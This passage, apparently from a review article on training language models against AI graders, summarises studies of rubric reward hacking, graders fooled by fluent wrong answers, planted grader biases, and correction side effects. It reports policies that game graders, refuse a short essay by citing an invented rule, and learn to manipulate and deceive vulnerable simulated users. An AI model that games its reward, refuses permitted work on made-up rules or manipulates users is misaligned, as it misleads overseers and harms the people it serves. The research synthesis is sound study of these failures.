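| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests that the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

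Mu and colleagues combined the two columns into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which was 97.1 for the model trained with rules and 91.7 for the one trained on human labels. This score gives equal weight to refusing a safe request and answering a dangerous one. A developer more worried about dangerous answers could reasonably prefer the model trained on human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an AI grader found disallowed content in 0.2% of its answers, compared with about 4% for the model trained with rules.

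Even simple questions need a capable grader. On answers the researchers had labelled themselves, the largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%. With the same written rules, policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests, apparently because those graders mainly rewarded refusals.

### What a rubric leaves out

Rules for refusals can cover thousands of similar prompts, but a medical or scientific question needs its own criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write a rubric for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. The model sorts the criteria into four categories (essential, important, optional and pitfall) and gives each one a weight. Completeness counts as important, but conciseness is optional, and the model includes it only if brevity is valued.

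A rubric can reward a policy for adding material but penalize it little when that material is excessive or wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used an AI model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the grader to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

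During training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Multiplying these changes by the weights gives a rough idea of the incentive. The policy gained about 13 points of reward from the first change and lost about 0.2 from the second. If it had failed every criterion in the second group, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

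The researchers then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare this medical policy with the model it started from. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

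Only AI judges made this comparison. But they usually favour longer answers, and training had made the answers much longer, so their preference for the starting model is more convincing. The policy had also trained with the more accurate of the study's two graders, so the grader's mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the decline. The paper doesn't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, because the researchers did not train another policy on rebalanced rubrics.

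Having experts write the criteria may reduce the imbalance toward rewarding what a response includes, without removing it. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, criteria that reward the presence of something still carried 76.1% of the weight.

### When the grader doesn't follow the rubric

Even a complete rubric would need a grader to apply it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also examined 53,447 cases in which the training grader accepted a criterion that all three judges rejected.

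The instructions required the grader to reject a criterion if any part was unmet. Yet in the largest group of errors, 32.9%, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. In another 21.1%, the answer covered the right topic without making the required claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same.

Splitting compound criteria into single questions, as Mu and colleagues did, might prevent the first kind of error. It would help less with the second, because the grader would still have to distinguish a specific claim from a general discussion of the topic. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, policies exploited the largest non-reasoning grader even after it received the gold judge's own rubrics, which also suggests that better criteria have limits.

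### Preferences that no rubric mentions

A grader can also reward features that have nothing to do with the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such preferences deliberately so that they could see when a policy found them. The reward was

rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus was 1 if the answer had the planted feature and 0 if it didn't. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular layout. The researchers tested each one on instruction-following prompts and on health prompts, always with the same 4-billion-parameter policy.

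This is the study, cited by Gupta and Joshi, in which policies exploited six of eight artificial biases. The table gives an odds ratio for each of the six, measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did, so a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

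| Prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Final test score | Final test score with no planted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
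| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

On each set of prompts, the policy took longer to exploit features with lower odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers good. A feature that tends to appear in bad answers isn't reinforced this way, so the policy takes longer to learn to exploit it.

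Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. On health prompts, the model's score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 at the end. There was no sign of the problem in the first 400 steps, so a trial run stopped at that point would have missed it.

The planted bonus was large and consistent, and the researchers tested only one small policy. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric doesn't protect against a preference in the grader, but not how often real graders have preferences this strong.

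Two recent proposals try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Leaving out criteria can't make up for one that nobody wrote. If all criteria have equal weight and the same number remain each time, an answer's average score over the random selections equals its score on the full rubric. Repairing the rubric could add the missing criterion if a person or model identifies it. Neither change would remove a grader's bias toward self-praise, though a repaired rubric could include a penalty for it.

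### Does a grader's explanation show why it chose an answer?

Asking a grader to give reasons for its scores may help developers catch preferences that the criteria don't mention, but only if those reasons reflect what determined the scores.

Constitutional AI gave an early indication that written principles, rubrics and stated reasons might not make an AI grader harder to exploit. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were usually less harmful anyway. When large models revised their answers without criticizing them first, the revisions were almost as good, so most of the improvement did not depend on the criticism that appeared to explain it.

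Written reasoning can make a grader more accurate even if it is a poor guide to how the grader reached its verdict. In the same paper, large models chose the better of two answers more often when they reasoned first.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested how easily irrelevant cues change AI graders' verdicts and explanations. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The researchers varied the labels on the summaries. Some labels attributed a summary to a language model or to an older summarizing program, and others were badges that carried no information. In separate tests, the researchers padded one summary or made its tone more confident.

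The experiment compared three ways of prompting the grader. With the plain prompt, the grader had to give a verdict and a short explanation. The second prompt added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. With the third, the grader first had to collect notes and quotations on each criterion, without giving a verdict, and then score the summaries using only those notes.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Named criteria | Evidence first |
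|---|---|---|---|
| Called equivalent summaries a tie | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed its verdict when the researchers reversed the labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift in verdicts towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift in verdicts towards the confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that matched the padding cue | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

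Naming the criteria helped the five graders recognize equivalent summaries, but it also made them more responsive to padding and confident wording. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency let the graders reward an assertive tone. A grader can thus cite an acceptable criterion for a verdict that depends on something else.

However, the prompt with named criteria was not a good test of careful reasoning. In the printed version, the verdict comes before the explanation, although the paper describes the prompt as making the grader work through the criteria before deciding. A language model writes its output in order, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict. The result shows the effect of mentioning criteria, and a grader that scored each criterion before reaching a verdict might behave differently.

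Another figure in the paper is doubtful. When labels changed but the verdict didn't, the explanations reportedly differed by 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is (1 − similarity) / 2, where similarity runs from −1 to 1, so explanations of the same two summaries would need a similarity of −0.5 or lower. Texts on the same subject rarely score that low. In the padding test, the same formula gave differences of only 0.08–0.28.

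Collecting evidence first gave more encouraging results. Part of the improvement could come from graders declaring more ties, which leaves fewer preferences to change. But graders given named criteria also declared many ties and were still the easiest to sway, so ties probably aren't the whole explanation. The paper gives no confidence intervals and covers only summaries, and its graders are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

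The experiment also used fixed summaries, whereas a policy in training can adapt to a grader that has to quote evidence. The notes could quote either the source document or the summaries, and a policy controls what its own summary contains. The policy that invented a rule to justify its refusals likewise supplied its own evidence. Requiring a grader to quote evidence protects better when the evidence has to come from a source the policy can't write.

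## Are the faults that AI graders reward harder for people to notice?

Some faults that AI graders reward are easier for people to notice than the ones human raters reward. An AI grader can reward gibberish that any reader would reject, whereas if human raters reward a fault, some people have already missed it or liked it. But AI graders also reward faults that people would struggle to find, and it isn't known whether AI or human graders leave more of these hard-to-find faults behind.

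How hard a fault is to notice depends on what a person has to do to find it. A person can spot gibberish by reading one answer. Finding a wrong step in a fluent solution takes time and sometimes expertise. A habit of recommending one brand may look harmless in every answer and become obvious only when someone compares many of them. Some changes in the model's behavior appear only when people use it for something other than the task it was trained on.

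### Plain faults that nobody reads

Several policies trained against AI graders learned faults that people would easily notice. One answered mathematics problems with a single symbol or gibberish. Another refused to write a short essay, citing an invented rule.

Obvious faults can survive because a training run produces far more answers than anyone reads. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies for at least 150 steps with 64 answers per step, so even the shortest runs produced 9,600 answers. At a minute each, reading them all would take 160 hours. Developers therefore follow training mostly through scores, and if an AI grader rewards a fault, its scores will make training look successful. Researchers discovered the invented rules by reading the answers, not from the scores.

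Reading a small sample of answers is enough to find a plain fault if the fault is common. If a share s of answers has the fault, the chance that n randomly chosen answers all lack it is (1 − s)ⁿ. A sample of ten will miss a fault found in half of all answers about once in a thousand times. If only 1% of answers have the fault, even a sample of 100 will miss it about 37% of the time.

People who do read the work may disagree with the AI grader. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one language model revised an essay repeatedly while another scored each draft and gave feedback. Neither model was being trained, so the writer could improve its scores only by responding to the feedback. The AI grader's scores rose without a matching rise in human scores. The size of the model and how much context the writer and grader shared both affected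 how severe this was.

Whatever raised the AI grader's scores for those essays did not raise the human readers' marks as much. This doesn't show that the readers noticed a fault, since a reader can give a revised essay the same mark as before without being able to say what is wrong with it.

### Fluent solutions with a mistake in them

Wang's experiment used GSM8K, school-level word problems whose answers a program can check. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang gave the grader the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the probabilities the grader assigned to "yes" and "no". Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and grader and tested the policies on 200 problems that weren't in the training data.

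Wang recorded how many test answers the graders accepted in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in all 11 they accepted more after training. But average accuracy on the test problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12, and it fell with weaker graders. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's test accuracy at step 150 |
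|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger grader less. Size was a poor predictor across families, since the three largest graders ended up accepting from 47% to 89% of wrong answers. The within-family comparison is cleanest for Qwen, because the large and small graders in the other two families came from different releases.

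Wang also trained both policies with a program that rewarded only correct answers. The larger policy's test accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it could learn from a correct reward. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain, so the AI graders may not be the reason its accuracy stayed flat when they were used. They probably did cause the falls to 9% and 2%, since the smaller policy's accuracy stayed at about 32% with the correct reward.

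Most of the wrong solutions that the graders accepted were fluent. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader, which was the hardest to fool, gave this solution 0.82 out of 1.

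A person who redoes the sum will catch this mistake in seconds, but one who follows the reasoning and trusts the arithmetic may miss it. Most of the other mistakes take longer to find. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, 127 had the wrong plan, such as a missing step or a wrong operation, while 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. A reader more or less has to solve the problem to find a wrong plan. An AI agent classified the mistakes, ran all of the study's computations and wrote its first draft, although Wang directed the work and read the sampled answers.

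For most graders, the wrong answers they accepted were shorter than the wrong answers they rejected, so length does not explain why they were accepted. Some of the accepted answers had faults that a person could notice without checking the work. Late in training, a grader with 0.6 billion parameters accepted 97% of the wrong answers that were cut off at the length limit.

The evidence is mixed on whether better graders let through only subtler mistakes, which people would also find harder to notice. Arithmetic slips made up about the same share of accepted answers with all three Qwen2.5 graders (10, 12 and 9 out of 40). But when Wang gave a Llama grader the wrong answers that the Qwen graders had accepted, it rarely accepted those from the weakest Qwen grader and sometimes accepted those from the two stronger ones. A mistake that two different graders accept may be more convincing in general,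 although some of the supposedly wrong answers that the strongest Qwen grader accepted were correct, and the checking program had misread them.

Wang did not test whether people notice these mistakes, or whether they notice them less often after training. Small models make ordinary mistakes like these anyway. The largest Qwen grader accepted 16% of the wrong answers before training and 47% later, so something about those answers must have changed, but the error counts don't show what changed or whether it would affect a human reader.

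Accuracy figures from the training run could also have reassured a developer. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen grader, the share of the larger policy's training answers that were correct rose from 51% at the start to 74% at its peak, while its accuracy on the test problems hardly changed. The two figures differ because a policy's training answers are sampled with some randomness, whereas Wang's test used its most likely answer. After 50 steps, the policy's sampled answers to the test problems had become 23 points more accurate, but its most likely answers had improved by only about 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Training had mostly made the sampled answers resemble answers that the policy could already give. The same thing happened early in training with the correct reward, so it isn't a sign of exploitation, but it would make the lack of progress harder to see.

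### Explanations that don't help people decide

It's harder for a reader to check whether an explanation is helping than to check a sum. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. People read a short Reddit post and decided whether a person or an AI model had written it. Each post came with a list of features to look for, but no verdict.

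The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, using explanations from three leading models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers then trained a small model to predict people's decisions from the post and the explanation, and used its predictions to train Qwen 3.6 to write better explanations. The reward, before penalties for length and for straying from the original model, was

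max(1 + ln q, −5)

where q is the predicted probability that a person will decide correctly. An explanation with a q of 0.9 earns about 0.89, and one with a q of 0.5 earns about 0.31.

The researchers trained another copy of Qwen 3.6 on AI preferences instead, using Direct Preference Optimization. An AI grader, also Qwen 3.6, chose the better explanation in each pair. The researchers trained a third copy with the same method as the first, but on decisions from an AI model simulating a participant.

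In the final test, 693 people made 7,455 decisions on new posts. After adjusting for post difficulty and participant skill, Shu and colleagues estimated that people were right 63.7% of the time with explanations trained on human decisions, 55.1% with those trained on simulated decisions, and 51.0% with those trained on AI preferences, which were therefore of almost no use to them.

One possible reason is that the grader usually favored explanations that made AI-written posts seem human. For example, one AI-written post described someone as "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. An explanation could point to the phrase's neat balance, which hints at an AI author, or to its informal emotional language, which hints at a human one. Both explanations sound sensible. Across AI-written posts, the grader chose the explanation that hinted at a human author in more than 83% of cases. People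 who saw explanations from a model trained on the grader's preferences recognized only 45.7% of AI-written posts.

The AI model may also have found an explanation sufficient because it could already recognize AI-written text and so needed less help than people did. When it played the part of a participant, it was right 76.4% of the time.

This study comes closer than Wang's to showing that an AI grader can reward a fault people don't notice, because it measured what people did. But participants did not say whether the explanations seemed good or bad. None of the explanations were trained on human preferences either, and people might have preferred the same unhelpful ones. Shu and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the design that helped them most. The study also had no group without explanations, so the final test can't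 show whether the explanations trained on AI preferences did any harm.

### Habits that look harmless in a single answer

People can't find some faults by checking answers one at a time. After Yue and Vance trained models with strict graders, the models refused to name capitals of former states that they could name before, but each refusal looked like an honest admission of ignorance. In early work on Constitutional AI, models added stock reassurance to most of their answers, but a reassuring sentence in a single answer is unobjectionable.

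Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a policy to show how such habits can spread. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" repeatedly and its worse answers didn't, mostly when the prompt contained the words "can you". They had GPT-4.1 rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the rankings. After training against the reward model, the policy mentioned AI in 100% of its answers, up from 19.4%.

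When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. It had ranked answers containing "AI" higher in the training data because they were better in other ways, but the labels recorded only which answer won. The reward model trained on those labels learned to prefer the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of similar pairs.

The researchers also tested a version that made the link on all prompts. It wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. If the reward model always picked an answer with the word when there was one, the share would be

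1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the share among single answers and N is the number of answers to choose from. With p at 45.4%, this gives 70% for two answers and 91% for four. The observed shares were 65.0% and 81.6%, rising to 97.2% with 16 answers, so the reward model came fairly close to always choosing the word.

Human raters would have taught a model much the same habit of mentioning AI. Hahm and colleagues asked 20 people to choose the best and worst of four answers to each of 50 prompts. In 36.05% of usable cases, the best answer mentioned AI and the worst one didn't, compared with 1.31% the other way round. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 41.21% and 0.12%.

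The survey included no question about whether people had noticed the repeated word. Someone who read ten such answers in a row would probably notice it. The same method also amplified promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, which could be harder to spot because recommending a brand is often reasonable and a user normally sees only their own conversations.

This habit spread only because it came with better answers, and it did not spread when answers with and without the word were about equally good. When those with the word were only slightly better, their share rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as the number of answers to choose from increased from one to 16. The researchers created this link deliberately, and they say it is still an open question whether ordinary training produces one. Since the link affected human and AI judgments in much the same way, replacing the raters would neither cause nor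 solve the problem.

A fault is also harder to notice when it appears only with certain users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

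The researchers tried using AI judges to filter out harmful answers during training. This helped in some settings, but in others it backfired and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The reward still came from the users' approval, so a policy could do well by pleasing the user in ways the judge didn't flag as harmful. Adding an AI judge to human feedback can therefore remove the most noticeable manipulation and leave some that is harder to notice. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real people would have noticed either kind.

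### Traits that pass through labels and scores

A person could read every training answer and still miss a fault that leaves no trace in any of them. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a grader's preferences can reach the model being trained without leaving such a trace. Both build on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.

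In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a policy wrote five continuations of a number sequence. The grader, another copy of the same model (Qwen 2.5 7B), was told in its instructions that it loved a certain animal. The researchers calculated how much more probable each continuation was under those instructions than under neutral ones. They labelled the continuation with the largest difference as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. After training on these labels, the policy answered multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal.

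To separate the effect of the labels from other effects of training, the researchers trained another copy of the model with every label reversed. When training used Direct Preference Optimization, the copy with normal labels gave the grader's animal a higher probability than the reversed copy did on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions. For pandas, the figure was 52%, about the same as chance.

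The effect mostly disappeared with a more ordinary grader. When the same model, with the same kind of instructions, chose between two continuations by naming one of them, the figures moved in the wrong direction, falling to 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A grader that had acquired the preference through its own training did better for lions and pandas but not for cats. The effect strengthened over repeated rounds of training, as the paper's abstract reports, but only when the policy learned by copying the preferred sequences. With Direct Preference Optimization, it weakened in the second round for all three animals.

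Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on scores instead of labels. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a grader scored each list by the log-probability it gave to that list. The grader was a copy of the same starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to favour one animal. The researchers trained a second copy of each model in the same way, but with a grader that favoured a different animal. They then measured whether the two trained models' preferences had moved apart in the direction of their graders' preferences.

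Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of policy, type of grader, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed an initial check because the starting policy wrote too few valid lists. The grader's preference passed to the policy in 17 of the other 46, after correcting for the number of combinations tested. Some of those 17 used lists made up only of numbers, which could not have contained an animal's name.

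The explanation is a version of the rule that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy. For the first training step,

change in preference ∝ correlation(d, k) × spread of d × spread of k

Here d is half the difference between the two graders' standardized scores for a list, and k is how much the policy's preference for the first animal rises when that list is made more probable. For example, a grader told to love one animal might give slightly higher scores to lists with larger numbers. The policy picks up the grader's preference, but only if making those lists more probable also makes the policy favour that animal.

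This accidental transfer seems to require closely related models. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with graders from the other model family and found no convincing transfer in any of 46 combinations. They also tried 8-billion-parameter graders, including one from the policy's own family, in 16 combinations and again found none. In two combinations where the preference had transferred, giving both policies the average of the two graders' scores removed the effect.

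The effects were also small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by a factor of about 1.07. The policies' freely written answers rarely changed, and the few changes were not convincing after allowing for the number of tests.

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with dispositions. They told the grader that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, while the policy still wrote only invented words or numbers. In seven of 12 combinations, the policy's description of its own manner shifted measurably at some point in training. By the end, it had moved towards the grader's disposition in four combinations and away from it in two. Where the description moved towards the grader's disposition, the choices it implied shifted by no more than one percentage point.

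A person reading the number lists could not predict these changes, and a person talking to the finished model would probably not notice changes this small. The graders in the main experiments also scored how probable a text was, whereas an ordinary AI grader judges how good it is. The results are therefore better evidence that this kind of transfer can happen than that it matters in practice. It probably happens only with AI graders, because it depended on the grader and the policy being nearly the same model, though neither study tested human raters. Developers do sometimes use the same model, or close relatives, as grader and policy.

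### Faults that human raters reward

Training on human judgments selects for faults that people accept. Raters miss these faults or like them, and other people will often react the same way. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more of a model's wrong answers after the model was trained on rewards derived from human judgments. Later criticism of the experiment's code leaves the results on the reading task in doubt.

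Training a model on an AI grader's judgments reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including faults. Whether people notice those faults depends on how much the grader's errors overlap with their own.

| Wrong answer | Share of the policy's answers | Accepted by the AI grader | Accepted by a hurried rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| Fluent solution with a wrong step | 4% | 10% | 40% |

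With the AI grader, 0.8% of the policy's answers are rewarded gibberish and 0.4% are rewarded fluent mistakes. The policy will probably exploit gibberish first, and people will catch 99% of it. With the human rater, the figures are 0.01% and 1.6%, so the policy learns to make fluent mistakes, and people miss 40% of them.

If the developer then repairs the AI grader so that it rejects all gibberish, the policy can exploit only fluent mistakes. Fewer wrong answers would earn a reward, but people would miss a much larger share of those that do. A better AI grader can therefore reward faults that are harder to notice, although Wang's error counts don't clearly show this happening.

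When people and AI graders reward the same fault, AI graders may reward it more strongly, as some did with length. But people are more likely to notice a fault that they dislike and AI graders reward, such as padding.

None of these studies measured how often people notice the faults that policies learn from each kind of grader. Wen and colleagues tested whether people could spot wrong answers, but only from policies trained on rewards based on human judgments or behaviour. Shu and colleagues tested people on the output of policies trained on AI preferences, but had no policies trained on human preferences for comparison. Hahm and colleagues had people and GPT-4.1 judge the same kind of answers, but trained no policy on the people's choices. Lee and colleagues trained policies on both human and AI labels, but raters' accuracy scores for the summaries did not differ significantly.

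To compare directly how easily people notice the faults, researchers would need to train one copy of a policy on human labels and another on AI labels, then give people a fixed time to judge unlabeled answers from both. They could then compare how often people accepted wrong answers before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did. People would also need to read many answers from the same model, because a habit such as promoting one brand would not be apparent from a single answer.

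## How can a developer tell whether a bias was removed or only moved?

To find out whether a correction removed a bias, a developer has to test the policy trained on the corrected reward. Testing the grader on a fixed set of answers isn't enough. For example, if a developer deducts points for length, the policy will probably write shorter answers, but it may also pick up another habit that the reward model scores highly.

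*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines corrections that reduce a reward's dependence on one feature and change how the policy uses others. In the paper, the audit distribution is the set of prompts and answers the developer uses to test the grader, such as a benchmark of answer pairs. The policy-induced distribution is the set of answers the trained policy writes. Developers usually design and check a correction on the audit distribution, but it needs to work on the policy's own answers.

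The simplest correction treats the reward on the audit answers as a weighted sum of features plus a remainder, then subtracts the part due to length:

corrected reward = original reward − g × length

Here g is the weight of length in that sum. On the audit answers, the subtraction sets this weight to exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The corrected reward will therefore always pass a test for length bias on those answers, regardless of how the correction affects the policy.

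### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the answers' true quality changed and whether the average level of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about quality once the other features are known.

| Quality of the answers | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
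|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| The same | No useful effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, or because the feature carried real information about quality. To tell which, the developer can try partial corrections of different sizes. If one of them improves on the original policy, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature was probably worth rewarding.

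The term "substitution" is slightly misleading because the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. For example, a correction for length that also made answers less sycophantic would count as contaminated success.

### Why a fixed test can't separate the outcomes

A simplified version of the proof uses three features: length, confident wording and true quality. The original reward is their sum, and the correction removes length from it. The three features are unrelated in the audit answers. Four developers use the same reward, correction and audit answers but start from different policies.

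If the features follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the correction has these effects:

change in confidence = −(correlation between length and confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation between length and quality) / β

The correlations are those in the starting policy's answers, and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The table sets β to 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
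|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

A policy rewarded for length also gets more of whatever usually accompanies length in its answers. If its long answers are full of hedges, rewarding length holds confidence down, and removing that reward lets confidence rise. (In the paper's own example, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls. The proof works either way.)

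All four developers get the same ranking accuracy, win rates and correlation between length and reward, because they have the same reward, correction and audit answers. Knowing the true quality of every audit answer wouldn't change this, nor would adding harder pairs or more features to the audit set.

The proof depends on the audit answers differing from the starting policy's answers. If the audit answers come from the starting policy, a developer who knows β can estimate what the trained policy would do by weighting each answer by exp(reward/β). The estimate is poor when training leads to answers that the starting policy rarely writes, such as refusals that cite an invented rule.

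The proof also shows only that audit scores can mislead, not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy predicted the ranking of the resulting policies fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model was used to pick the best of several answers and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. Audit scores are therefore useful, but they can't show for certain whether a particular correction worked.

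Rankings also don't show the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change any of the grader's choices, but it has the same effect on training as halving β. Since a correction usually changes the spread of rewards, Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after.

### The measurements that would be enough

A second theorem states that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring quality and every spurious feature in answers from both policies. The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes. Making the measurements is much harder, because it requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features. A developer with only a partial list can claim at most "no substitution within the measured panel", in the paper's words.

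Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from re-tests run for the survey. Another 12 found that the policy improved but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other biases.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

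Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty by training Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four copies at each setting, for 600 steps each. They then asked each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state how likely each answer was to be right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the correct ones.

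| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
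| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success. The models trained without a penalty kept their original confidence and accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the damage. The changes in sycophancy (last row) were not statistically significant.

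The paper classes this as harmful substitution, with overconfidence replacing length bias. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence.

The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to give low scores, but they didn't test whether the reward model's bias toward confident answers caused the shift. They also didn't measure refusals. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the accuracy of 0.41 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

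The same kind of penalty can have different side effects in other settings. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 re-test of the length penalty used by Singhal and colleagues, in which the remaining fault was overcautious refusal. The researchers who ran the re-test identified this fault from examples and didn't compare how often it occurred with and without the penalty.

A length penalty could also encourage agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that an AI judge labelled as endorsing the poster were 124.5 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the post. But when the researchers measured sycophancy by separately asking the models who was at fault, they found no reliable link with length.

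### A correction that passed its own test

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) introduced a correction that estimates the typical reward for answers of each length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, then used each model to select one of 64 answers to every prompt.

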